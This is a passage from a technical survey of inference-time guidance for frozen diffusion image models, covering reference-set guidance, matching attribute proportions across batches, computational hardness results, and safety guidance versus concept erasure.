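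Semi-Parametric Guidance, from the same paper, learns which shared features to transfer. It is a separately trained model, so it doesn't steer a frozen one. An attention layer averages the references using learned weights, and a second network adds the detail. During training, the model has to predict each image from a noisy version of it and a set of other images, so it can't copy the target from the set. With references that all had white backgrounds, it reproduced the objects without the background. Trained on animal faces, it reached an FID of 23.26, about the same as the 23.11 of an ordinary model trained on the same data. Users can swap the reference set after training.

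### The GenEval comparison

Curvo and colleagues tested Reference-Mean Guidance on all 553 prompts of GenEval, with a separate set of 20 reference images for each prompt:

| Method | GenEval | Running time | ImageReward | LPIPS variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 80.1 | 1× | 1.214 | 0.557 |
| Best of 4 | 83.4 | 4.1× | 1.286 | 0.549 |
| Prompt optimisation | 84.2 | 7.9× | 1.312 | 0.562 |
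| Noise optimisation (ReNO) | 83.5 | 19.4× | 1.250 | 0.457 |
| Reference-Mean Guidance | 91.2 | 1.02× | 1.164 | 0.395 |

The largest gain was on prompts about the position of objects, where the score rose from 65 to 94. For these prompts, Curvo and colleagues built the references by tiling pictures of single objects into the required arrangement. The references therefore showed the arrangement being tested, and none of the other methods saw them. Curvo and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a measure of what a small set of images adds. The running times also exclude the preparation of 553 reference sets. A fairer comparison would be with IP-Adapter, a trained add-on that accepts images as prompts, but the paper doesn't include one.

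But guidance also reduced the variety among the four images generated for each prompt to 71 percent of the unguided model's. ImageReward fell as well, though only on the position and counting prompts, whose references were tiled. The white borders between the tiles appeared in the outputs and probably caused the drop, although Curvo and colleagues haven't confirmed this by repeating the test without borders.

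### Copying the references

A method that follows a small set of examples can reproduce them. For the hospital, that would mean releasing real patients' X-rays as synthetic data. Training on the examples carries this risk too. In the tests of MMD Guidance, the model trained from scratch on 500 faces visibly memorised them.

Fully minimising MMD would also lead to copying. If the batch has as many images as there are references, the empirical MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only when the batch is an exact copy of the reference set. Repulsion only ensures that each reference is copied once, instead of one reference many times. The cubic kernel has the same minimum if the references' codes are linearly independent, because the third moments then determine the codes. With 100 codes of thousands of entries each, this condition normally holds. In practice, the guidance is weak and the diffusion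 model's own steps counteract it, so the batch stays far from this minimum. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues don't measure how close their outputs come to individual references, and higher coverage or lower FD doesn't rule out copying.

Curvo and colleagues do measure it, using SSCD, a network trained to recognise altered copies of an image. They compared each of their 2,212 GenEval outputs with the 20 references for its prompt and recorded the highest similarity:

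| | Mean | 95th percentile | Share above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0 |
| Reference-Mean Guidance | 0.525 | 0.711 | 0 |

No output exceeded 0.85, and Curvo and colleagues found no direct copies when they inspected the closest pairs. This result applies only to one detector and the default settings, and guidance still clearly moved the outputs toward individual references. Schedules that kept guidance strong late in sampling gave outputs much closer to single references.

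These figures also don't show how much similarity to expect without copying. Two independent pictures of a pink elephant resemble each other, so the unguided model is a poor control. Real images from the target distribution that the guidance never used would be a better one. If the hospital's generated X-rays were closer to the 100 references than other X-rays from the same machine are, the sampler would be reproducing details of particular patients.

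## Matching proportions across a whole set of samples

A sampler that follows a list of target proportions has no reference images to copy. Suppose 70 percent of the faces a model generates are women's and the user wants 50 percent. Methods that steer each image separately can often meet this target, even though it applies to the whole set and not to any single face.

### When one image at a time is enough

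If the user knows the base shares, the density ratio is 0.5/0.7 = 5/7 for every woman's face and 0.5/0.3 = 5/3 for every man's. Reweighting by these two numbers gives exactly half women and leaves the distribution within each group alone. The simplest way to do this is to keep every man and a random three sevenths of the women. That keeps 60 percent of the images, so the user generates 1.67 images for each one kept. Given a classifier trained on noisy images, one can guide instead of discarding. The exact correction is the gradient of the logarithm of

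$$h_t(x)=\tfrac57\,P(\text{woman}\mid x_t=x)+\tfrac53\,P(\text{man}\mid x_t=x).$$

*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) gives a general version of this result. Let a(x) list the attributes of an image x, and suppose their averages must equal a*. The distribution that meets this requirement and is closest to the base p(x) in KL divergence is proportional to p(x) exp(κ·a(x)) for some fixed vector κ. So an ordinary per-image reward is enough, once one knows κ. In the example, that reward is a bonus of log(7/3), about 0.85, for every man's face.

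The base shares needn't be known in advance. Smith and colleagues estimate κ from N base samples by maximising

$$\kappa\cdot a^*-\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n}e^{\kappa\cdot a(x_n)}\Big),$$

which has no false optima. They then fine-tune the model, but the same reward could steer a frozen one. The estimate fails if the samples don't span the target, for instance because a wanted group never appears among them. In one of their simulations, it broke down with more than 30 simultaneous constraints.

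If the model accepts labels, the user doesn't need κ. They can draw a label for each image in the target proportions and sample from p(x | label) with w = 1. They can also fix the counts at 50 women and 50 men in every 100 images and shuffle the order. Each image on its own still follows q, but the number of women no longer varies by about five between sets of 100.

With text-to-image models, the label can be included in the prompt. *EquiSteer* (2026) changes the network's internal signals instead. If a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" doesn't specify gender, the method removes any existing gender signal and adds a chosen one. Across four models, this reduced the average gap from parity by up to 87 percent, without coordinating the images in a batch.

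Matching proportions is harder with an unconditional model, which takes no labels. It is also harder for a continuous attribute such as age, because the two weights become a ratio of densities that one has to estimate over the whole range. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) tests such a target, portraits of men with ages spread evenly from 40 to 79. Usually a classifier also has to assign each image to a group, and it makes mistakes.

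### Steering a batch by optimal control

Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, steer a whole batch of M images toward a list of target proportions π. They argue that a reward for a single image generally can't evaluate whether a population meets a goal. This is true, but by Smith and colleagues' theorem, a per-image reward can still produce the distribution that meets the goal.

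Their method adds a push u_t, called a control, to every image at every step of the deterministic sampler. It chooses all the pushes together to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi)+\frac{\rho}{2}\int_0^T\sum_{i=1}^M\|u_t^{(i)}\|^2\,dt,\qquad \hat\pi_k=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M P\big(k\mid x_0^{(i)}\big).$$

Here π̂ averages a classifier's probabilities over the finished batch, and ρ sets the price of pushing. The optimisation starts with all pushes at zero and repeats four operations:

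1. Run the sampler from noise to clean images with the current pushes.
2. Classify the finished images and compute the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to each one.
3. Carry these gradients backward through the sampler to find how a push at each step would change the result.
4. Shrink every push by 1 to 5 percent and add a small push in the direction that lowers the divergence.

The images affect one another only through the average in the second operation. The classifier scores finished images, so the method avoids the error that comes from scoring a blurry prediction of the clean image.

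The tests used an unconditional model of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and two face models. One baseline was unguided sampling. The other, a form of particle guidance, applied the same KL cost to the predicted clean images at each step. The table gives results for equal shares, using the diffusion version of the face model. "Misplaced" is the total variation distance, the percentage of images that would have to change group:

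| Target | Misplaced, unguided | Misplaced, stepwise | Misplaced, control | FID, unguided | FID, stepwise | FID, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 groups | 8.3 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 15.5 | 22.4 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 18.6 | 28.7 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 30.7 | 12.6 |
| Faces, gender | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 50.7 | 78.0 | 48.4 |
| Faces, age | 21 | 15 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 114.8 | 48.6 |
| Faces, race | 56 | 37 | 2.8 | 50.7 | 104.4 | 45.6 |
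| Faces, all three jointly | 56.6 | 44.4 | 11.2 | 46.3 | 127.0 | 41.3 |

Optimal control did best in every row. It also handled skewed targets, matching a 70 to 30 gender split almost exactly. The FID gains are harder to interpret. For CIFAR-100, the comparison images follow the target shares, so matching those shares lowers FID even if no individual image improves.

The method needs a lot of computation, and Luan and colleagues report that it is about 15 times slower than the stepwise baseline. With ten rounds, 18 sampling steps and a batch of 32, it took 260 milliseconds per image and 3.9 gigabytes of memory for the whole batch on an H200 graphics card. With a batch of 256, the time fell to 203 milliseconds per image, but the memory rose to 29.5 gigabytes.

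They don't compare steering with discarding surplus images, which could use the same classifier. By their estimate, a backward step takes two to three times as much computation as a forward one, so ten rounds take 30 to 40 times as much as unguided sampling. Discarding takes less computation unless some group has to become more than 30 times as common. For gender, where the unguided split was about 54 to 46, discarding would require generating roughly 1.1 images per image kept. The case for steering is strongest for the joint target, which has 24 groups, some probably very rare.

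### Which images change group

Fairness guidance, from Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, has a similar goal but takes much less computation. A linear classifier reads the diffusion network's internal features at each noise level. The method averages its predictions over a batch of about 100 images, measures their distance from the target shares, and adjusts the features to reduce it. Parihar and colleagues compared this with assigning a label to each image in advance and guiding it there with the same classifier. The base model generates celebrity faces, and the target was an even split. The errors below are in percentage points, converted from the fairness discrepancy, a distance between average predicted shares and target shares:

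| Method | Gender error | FID | Eyeglasses error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 12.6 | 54.6 | 17.7 | 75.2 |
| Labels assigned in advance | 8.0 | 51.5 | 8.3 | 57.6 |
| Fairness guidance | 3.5 | 50.3 | 1.0 | 51.8 |

Parihar and colleagues conclude that assigning labels is too restrictive. Their classifier provides little information at high noise, so guidance becomes effective only after many faces have formed clearly male or female features, and forcing those faces to change distorts them. This objection to late guidance doesn't apply to a model that accepts labels, because it uses them from the first step, before the proportions are settled.

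On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two approaches had similar errors. For "a photo of a doctor", the error fell from 25 percentage points to 1.5 with assigned labels and 1.1 with fairness guidance. For "a photo of a firefighter", the error was 6.9 points with assigned labels, 6.6 with fairness guidance, and 2.5 with Fair Diffusion, an older method that adds gender terms to the prompt.

Fairness guidance mostly converts images near the classifier's boundary, because they need the smallest change. Parihar and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the change doesn't damage those images. But it also changes the distribution within each group. If conversion raises the share of men from 30 to 50 percent, 40 percent of the men in the final set are converted faces, many of them close to the boundary. Reweighting would instead make every type of male face more common by the same factor.

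Luan and colleagues' method probably has the same bias. Penalizing the squared strength of the steering leads to the exact correction when the sampler is random. Their sampler is deterministic, so the penalty measures how strongly the method steers individual images, and it is smallest when the method converts borderline ones. Consistent with this, they explain their age results by saying that the method makes minimal edits to details such as wrinkles and face shape. The resulting "senior" faces may be middle-aged faces with added wrinkles.

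### Images that repel one another

The original particle guidance, from Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, has no target shares. It generates n images together and adds to each one's score the gradient of

$$-\frac{\alpha_t}{2}\sum_{i,j}k_t(x_i,x_j),$$

where k_t measures similarity, so the images push one another apart. (MMD Guidance has a similar term, but balances it with attraction to references.) On Stable Diffusion 1.5, batches of four became more varied at the same match to the prompt. The gains were larger for generating the 3D shapes that a molecule can take. The median share of generated shapes close to a known one rose from 56.9 to 78.1 percent, and the median share of known shapes found rose from 80.0 to 82.6 percent.

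Repulsion can make samples more varied without giving them the right proportions. If it is so strong that two faces generated together never have the same gender, half the output will be women whether the base model's share of women is 70 or 90 percent, which is correct only if the target is half. The similarity measure also determines what varies, so repulsion may produce four women in front of four different backgrounds.

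In this example, repulsion changes the distribution of each image as well as the relation between them. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed repulsion doesn't preserve the single-image distribution, and derive a way to learn a correction. In *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance*, Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya (2026) tried to avoid the distortion with pushes that swirl images around without changing their density. They proved that such pushes can't make independent images more varied, because the batch stays independent. Their method, EDDY, therefore starts from negatively correlated noise. They draw n noise vectors, subtract the average from each and multiply by √(n/(n − 1)), which leaves each vector exactly Gaussian.

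Once the images depend on one another, EDDY can also shift each image's distribution. This shift was small in a test with five equally common clusters, where six statistical tests found no change in the distances and angles of individual samples from their clusters. In the same test, five EDDY samples reached more clusters than the average of 3.36 for five independent samples. On three text-to-image models, EDDY gave better image quality than particle guidance at the same variety. Part of the added variety came from the sampler's coarse steps and might disappear with finer ones.

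### The effects of dependence

Dependence between samples can help a set match its target proportions. Luan and colleagues' 0.5 percent error for gender is five faces out of 960, whereas independent draws from a perfectly balanced sampler would miss by about 12 on average. But the usual error bars assume independent images, so they can be wrong for a test set made in coordinated batches. In *Score-Regularized Joint Sampling with Importance Weights for Flow Matching*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) learn weights that remove the bias from averages over jointly drawn samples.

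A loss computed on a small batch also penalises correct samplers. If a sampler follows the target exactly and the classifier is certain of each image, a batch of M images in K groups has an expected KL divergence of about (K − 1)/(2M). For two groups and 20 images, that is 0.025. Luan and colleagues found that uniform targets needed about five times as many images per batch as groups, and skewed targets needed up to ten times as many.

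Matching proportions in every batch works worst for rare groups. If 1 percent of X-rays should show some finding, about 82 percent of batches of 20 should contain none, but the loss penalizes any batch that deviates from 1 percent. A sampler can avoid the penalty by producing 20 images that each have a 1 percent predicted chance of showing the finding. Smith and colleagues use a squared penalty when fine-tuning and subtract the part due to sampling noise. Takakura and colleagues note that their guidance is generally biased for a finite batch when the reward depends non-linearly on the distribution. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that suitably weighted interacting samples follow the exact target, but only in the limit of an infinite population.

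Estimating the reward first and then keeping it fixed avoids the dependence. *Imaginative Generative AI* (2026) recommends this for a reward that depends on the output's covariance, because only a fixed reward gives independent samples from a well-defined target. For the faces, this would mean estimating κ from a separate set of base samples and then generating each image independently.

### What the classifier counts

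A sampler can match a classifier's counts and still miss the real proportions. Suppose a classifier recognises 98 percent of women and 90 percent of men. If p is the true share of women, it reports

$$\hat p=0.98\,p+0.10\,(1-p).$$

A reported 50 percent then means a true share of 45.5 percent. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, checked this effect on thousands of hand-labelled generated faces. For one generator, a gender classifier with about 97 percent accuracy gave a share that was off by 4.98 percent of the true value. Correcting for the classifier's known error rates reduced the error to 0.62 percent.

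In the example, the user could aim for a reported 54 percent to get a true 50. This works only if the classifier's error rates stay the same under guidance, and they may not, because guidance favours any change that shifts the classifier's output, including changes that exploit its mistakes. Luan and colleagues measure the fairness discrepancy with the same classifier that steers the images, so such mistakes don't show up in their scores. Their race labels came from a second classifier rather than from people, which adds another source of error.

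Hand-labelling is a more reliable check. With 400 guided images, each from a separate batch, the standard error on a share near one half is 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large failure, but not to confirm the half-point accuracy measured with the classifier.

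## What a frozen model can and cannot be steered to

If hand-labelling shows that a guided sampler has missed its target, a better classifier or more computation can often bring it closer. But some targets can't be reached, because the base model may never produce the images the user wants or the right guidance may take too long to compute. Even perfect guidance doesn't change the model's weights, so it affects only the samples generated with it.

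### Images the base model never produces

Suppose some of the hospital's patients have a new kind of pacemaker that appears nowhere in the base model's training data. The base distribution p is then zero, or practically zero, for their X-rays. Multiplying zero by a density ratio leaves zero, so no reward can put such images into the tilted distribution, and neither best-of-n nor a particle method will produce one. Steering can produce images that are merely rare under p, but this takes a lot of computation because they have to appear among the samples before they can be given more weight.

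A gradient can still push a sample toward images that the base never produces, because the network returns a score for any input. But the network learned its scores from noisy training images, and *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) points out that they become unreliable where such images are rare. Let e_t(x) be the error in the network's score. Since q_t = p_t h_t, its average size under the target is

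$$\mathbb E_{x\sim q_t}\|e_t(x)\|^2=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_t}\big[h_t(x)\,\|e_t(x)\|^2\big].$$

Training keeps the model's average error small under the base distribution p_t, but the rate at which a correctly guided sampler visits a point x is h_t(x) times the base model's. Where h_t is 1,000, errors that add 0.001 to the average under the base distribution add 1 to the average under the target.

Diffusion samplers tolerate a small average error in the score if they have the target's score at every noise level. *The Tractability Landscape of Sampling with Inexact Scores* (Gu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods using only the clean target's score need large errors to be extremely rare, with probabilities that fall as fast as a Gaussian's tail. Under any weaker guarantee, no such method can efficiently remove the bias in general, even for well-behaved targets.

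### Experiments far from the training data

Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, separated score errors from the other errors of guidance by running the same samplers with learned and with exact scores. In their simplest test, a model learned three Gaussian distributions in the plane, a base p_0 and two conditions p_1 and p_2. One condition has variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the other has the reverse. The target combines the two conditions:

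$$q(x)\propto\frac{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

When the base has variance 20 in both directions, the target has variance 0.95 and lies well inside the training data, but when the base has variance 1.1, the target's variance rises to 5.2. About 4 percent of the target's samples then lie more than 3 units from the centre in both directions, compared with less than 0.1 percent of samples under either condition alone.

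Adding and subtracting the three scores gives only an approximate sampler, for the same reason as in classifier-free guidance. Soiffer and colleagues corrected it with the particle weights of Skreta and colleagues. The table gives the sliced Wasserstein distance to the target (an average over one-dimensional projections) for a model trained on 10,000 samples:

| Target | Scores | 1 particle | 16 particles | 256 particles |
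|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | learned | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Near the training data | exact | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| Far from the training data | learned | 0.85 | 2.01 | 2.83 |
| Far from the training data | exact | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

More particles bring the samples close to either target when the scores are exact, but make the result much worse when the scores are learned and the target is distant. The weights depend on the scores, so resampling favours particles whose weights are too high because of the network's errors.

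This is clearest in a third setting, where the base has variance 1. Adding the scores is then exactly right, and with exact scores all particles get equal weight, so any difference in weight comes from the network's errors. Going from one particle to 256 raised the distance from 0.39 to 2.82 with learned scores and left it at 0.11 with exact ones. More training data did help here, as the one-particle distance was 0.97 after training on only 100 samples, compared with the 0.39 above.

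Soiffer and colleagues also trained models on pictures of rooms. Steering with 16 particles reliably produced rooms with both a couch and a coffee table when the base data had equal shares of empty rooms, rooms with only a couch, rooms with only a coffee table, and rooms with both. When 95 percent of the base rooms were empty and rooms with both were rare throughout the training data, the two pieces never appeared together in the published samples, and the furniture was badly warped. Couches and paintings, which occupy different parts of a room, were easier to combine. The paper shows example images but does not report how often steering succeeded.

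Soiffer and colleagues conjecture from these results that no inference-time method can efficiently reach some targets of this kind. They have not proved this, and they tested only plain diffusion models trained for the purpose. They suggest that models that learn a more structured representation of a scene may extrapolate better.

How a model fails also depends on what its network predicts. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) distinguishes distorted images from realistic images that miss the requested class. Under strong guidance, networks trained to predict the clean image were the most stable, while those trained to predict noise failed catastrophically. One likely reason is that computing the clean image from predicted noise multiplies the network's error by √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t), which is above 100 at DDPM's highest noise level. This is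 a reason to choose a model that predicts clean images when using strong guidance.

Reference examples can supply some of what the base model lacks. In tests, MMD Guidance steered samples to a mixture of Gaussians outside the training region with 100 references. The hospital's X-rays could likewise show where the pacemaker belongs and roughly what it looks like, but the frozen network would still have to generate the pacemaker's fine detail.

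### Rewards that allow efficient sampling

Even if the target lies well within the base's range and the scores are exact, the correction may be hard to compute. The easiest case is a linear reward r(x) = v·x, such as the average brightness of an image. Moitra and colleagues show that the noisy target's score is then

$$\nabla\log q_t(x)=\frac{v}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}+\nabla\log p_t\!\left(x+\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,v\right).$$

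The sampler runs the frozen network on a shifted image and adds a constant to the output, so a guided step takes one network pass and no gradient. This works because multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its centre. Tilting the distribution of clean images by exp(v·x_0) therefore has the same effect as shifting the network's noisy input, apart from a factor that produces the constant.

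Take the earlier example of a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions whose target shifts every coordinate by 0.5. The log density ratio is linear, with v = (0.5, …, 0.5). The base score is −x at every noise level, so the formula gives

$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}-x-\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,v=-x+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v,$$

which is exactly the score of the noisy target. One guided run produces a correct sample, whereas plain reweighting needs about 270,000 draws.

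A real network may not achieve this, because the formula can require evaluating its score far outside the training range. At DDPM's last noise level, √ᾱ_t is below 0.01, so the shift is about 50 or more in every coordinate, while noisy base samples have a standard deviation of 1. The network's output then has to cancel almost all of the constant term. A 1 percent error in that output would leave a push of at least 0.5, when the correct push is below 0.005.

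Some quadratic rewards reduce to linear ones. Suppose r(x) = (u·x)²/2, which favours images that are extreme in either direction along u. For any number a,

$$e^{a^2/2}=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[e^{za}\big],$$

so the tilted distribution is a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z. Moitra and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. Lay out a grid of values of z.
2. For each z, estimate the normalising constant Z(z) = E_p[exp(z u·x)]. A plain average over base samples could need exponentially many draws, so the algorithm increases z in small steps and multiplies the ratios between neighbouring tilts.
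3. Pick a z with probability proportional to Z(z) exp(−z²/2).
4. Sample from the linear tilt with v = zu.

Alternating between drawing x given z and z given x would be simpler, but the sampler would stay in one mode for a very long time when the two modes are far apart. A positive z leads to an x in the right-hand mode, which leads to another positive z.

The method also works for sums of a few such squares, each with its own direction. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension of the image, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of directions. When that number is unrestricted, a reward can encode MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An efficient sampler for all such rewards would therefore solve MAX-CUT efficiently.

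*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends the method to any sufficiently smooth convex reward that depends on k linear features of the image. The extended method bounds the exponential of the reward from above by a sum of linear tilts, samples from that sum and removes the excess by rejection sampling. The number of tilts is at most (1 + 4LR)^k, where L bounds how steeply the reward can change and R is the range of the features. If LR = 10, the bound is 1,681 for two features and about 10^16 for ten.

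### A quadratic reward that encodes PARTITION

Changing the sign of the reward makes the problem hard even with a single direction. Moitra and colleagues prove this using PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. For example, the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 can be, since 3 + 1 + 1 = 2 + 2 + 1. No known algorithm is always fast on long lists of very large numbers.

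Write the numbers as a vector w of length d, and record a division as a vector x of +1s and −1s, one for each number. The two sums are equal exactly when w·x = 0. The base distribution picks each sign by a fair coin toss, so it is trivial to sample from. Its scores are easy too, because the predicted clean value of coordinate i is just tanh(√ᾱ_t x_i/(1 − ᾱ_t)). The reward is

$$r(x)=-(d+5)\,(w\cdot x)^2.$$

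A division with equal sums has reward 0 and weight 1. In any other division, the sums differ by at least 1, so its weight is at most e^(−(d+5)). There are fewer than 2^d such divisions, so their total weight is less than 0.005. If an equal division exists, the tilted distribution therefore puts at least 99.5 percent of its mass on equal divisions.

An efficient sampler for the tilted distribution would then solve PARTITION. An algorithm could draw a sample, round each coordinate to +1 or −1, and check whether the two sums are equal. The check succeeds with probability above 0.9 if an equal division exists, even when the sampler is slightly inaccurate, and always fails if none exists. Since PARTITION is NP-hard, every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

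This worst-case result shows that no fast method works for every base distribution and every reward of this form. Photographs look nothing like random sign vectors. The coefficients are also enormous, because PARTITION is hard only when the numbers in the list are exponentially large. The theorem doesn't rule out a sampler whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the coefficients, although Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists.

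All of these results assume exact scores. This strengthens the hardness result, since the problem stays hard even with perfect information about the base model. But it also means that the guarantees for the efficient samplers don't cover inexact scores, and Moitra and colleagues list the effect of score errors as an open problem.

### Restoring an image from measurements

When the measurement is linear, the log-likelihood that DPS uses to restore images is also a negative quadratic reward. In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove that restoration can be infeasible even when the measurements are only moderately precise. Their result therefore doesn't require enormous coefficients, but it does require many measurements instead of one.

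The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. Such a function f is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. It is easy to generate an image whose first half encodes random bits s and whose second half encodes f(s), by picking s and then computing f(s). But restoring the first half from the second requires inverting f.

The proof must also ensure that a network of reasonable size can represent the scores; otherwise, the difficulty might lie in the diffusion model itself. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of f(s) in the position of a very fine grid of values. Moderate noise blurs the grid and removes this information, so the scores are easy to compute at high noise. At low noise, the first half of the image reveals s, so the scores are again easy to compute.

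Rejection sampling always works, but it is slow. It generates samples from the base model and accepts each with a probability that depends on how well it fits the measurements. If a sample has a one-in-ten chance of fitting each of 20 independent measurements, accepting one takes about 10^20 draws. Gupta and colleagues show that, if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, no general method can do much better. This includes particle methods, which need exponentially many particles in the worst case.

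Yet people routinely get good results restoring images with diffusion models. Gupta and colleagues conclude that any theory of this success must rely on properties of real images that their construction lacks. Moitra and colleagues cite earlier work with two such conditions: measurements precise enough to give the target nearly a single smooth peak, or a base distribution that has this shape locally.

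### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

The tilted distribution rests on KL divergence as the measure of closeness to the base. Moitra and colleagues also consider the target that maximises

$$\mathbb E_q[r]-\lambda\,W_2^2(q,p),$$

where W_2 is the Wasserstein-2 distance. To sample from it, one draws y from the base model and moves it to the point x that maximises r(x) − λ‖x − y‖². The frozen sampler runs unchanged, and all the steering happens afterwards.

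In their example, the base is an equal mixture of Gaussians centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². With λ = 0.15, the best place to move y is 1 + y/2, halfway to 2. The two targets are very different:

| Distribution | Left group | Right group |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 percent, centred at −2 | 50 percent, centred at 2 |
| KL target | 11 percent, centred at −1.5 | 89 percent, centred at 2 |
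| Wasserstein target | 50 percent, centred at 0 | 50 percent, centred at 2 |

The KL target mostly changes the proportions of the two groups. The Wasserstein target keeps the proportions and moves the samples, putting half of them around 0, where the base density is about 30 times lower than at either mode. For images, a point halfway between two good pictures might look like a double exposure. Unlike the KL target, the Wasserstein target can contain samples that the base never produces.

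This freedom makes concave rewards tractable, because finding the best x becomes a convex optimisation problem. The PARTITION reward is concave, so its Wasserstein version is easy to solve. The solution moves each vector of signs toward the plane w·x = 0, where the coordinates need not be +1 or −1, so it no longer reveals an equal division. Other rewards become harder. Moitra and colleagues prove that Wasserstein alignment can encode MAX-CUT when the reward is a convex quadratic, at least when the problem fixes a maximum distance instead of penalising distance with a weight λ.

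The choice between a KL target and a Wasserstein target should depend on the user's purpose. If the hospital's machine makes every X-ray slightly brighter, a Wasserstein target is natural because it moves each sample. If the hospital sees more pneumonia, the KL target makes pneumonia images more common, while a Wasserstein target might add shadows to healthy lungs. The earlier methods that meet a gender target by converting borderline faces have a similar effect.

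### Guidance works only where someone applies it

Safety guidance for image models shows what it means to leave the weights unchanged. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, describe unwanted content in a text s and extend the formula of classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+w\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)-\gamma\big],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,s)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

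The factor μ is zero wherever the prompt isn't steering the image toward the unwanted content, so most harmless images change little. The correction starts only after the first few steps, which preserves the overall composition. An operator can make the correction stronger for children than for professional artists, or edit the text s, without any training.

The protection is in the operator's software, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. This matters to a company that publishes a model, but not to a hospital that generates its own X-rays.

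Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, therefore write the guidance into the weights. Their target for removing a concept c is

$$q(x)\propto\frac{p(x)}{p(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

a tilted distribution with reward −η log p(c | x). They fine-tune a copy of the model until its prediction for the prompt c matches

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big],$$

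which the frozen original supplies. This is classifier-free guidance with w = −η, so even a perfect copy would inherit its errors and generally miss the stated target. Training takes 1,000 updates and no new images.

Which weights are adjusted determines how far the change spreads. Gandikota and colleagues found that adjusting only the layers that take the prompt as input removed Van Gogh's style from images whose prompts named him, with little effect on other artists' styles. Adjusting the remaining layers also removed parts of his style from images in other artists' styles. This would be undesirable when removing one artist's style, but it is useful for removing content that can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

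Gandikota and colleagues call the removal permanent because it persists for anyone who runs the edited weights, but those users can also train the weights further. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that erasure research has given little attention to whether the removal survives later fine-tuning. Retraining on filtered data does not guarantee removal either. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector flagged 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 as explicit and 417 from version 2.0, which its developers had trained on filtered data for 150,000 GPU-hours.

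While it is applied, guidance can be at least as effective as changing the weights. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adapts the strength and timing of safety guidance to the current state of the image. On three sets of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, its best version let through less unwanted content than two weight-editing methods. It also had a better FID on ordinary captions, at 21.0 against 27.4 and 33.9. The comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model.

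### Fine-tuning toward the same target

Fine-tuning for a reward often has the same target as guidance. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) shows that several families of fine-tuning methods, including reinforcement learning and optimal control, amount to training the network to output the base score plus the exact correction. These methods therefore have to estimate the same average over clean completions, and differ in how they do it. Fine-tuning does this estimation during training, so sampling needs no guidance afterward. Guidance repeats the estimation for every image but can switch to a new reward immediately.

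The computational limit also applies to fine-tuning. The PARTITION theorem covers any fast procedure that ends with a sample from the target, which includes training a network and then sampling from it.

Retraining can overcome the limit set by the training data. For example, training an X-ray model on images of a new pacemaker would teach it scores that it never learned. Even without new data, *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2024) finds that repeatedly guiding a model and retraining it on its own samples can reach the global maximum of an objective. If the model is frozen, its original score keeps pulling samples back toward the base distribution, so guidance can't raise the objective indefinitely. Maximizing an objective is different, though, from sampling the tilted distribution, which stays within the base distribution's range whichever method is used to sample it.

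Fine-tuned models can also drift further from the base model than the reward requires. The usual KL penalty applies to each sampling step. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) instead penalises changes in the distribution of finished images, measured by MMD or Fréchet distance. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this penalty reduced drift by up to 12 percent and raised diversity by up to 29 percent at the same reward. Fine-tuning can do worse than guidance when there are few examples. With 500 face photographs, it did worse than MMD Guidance.

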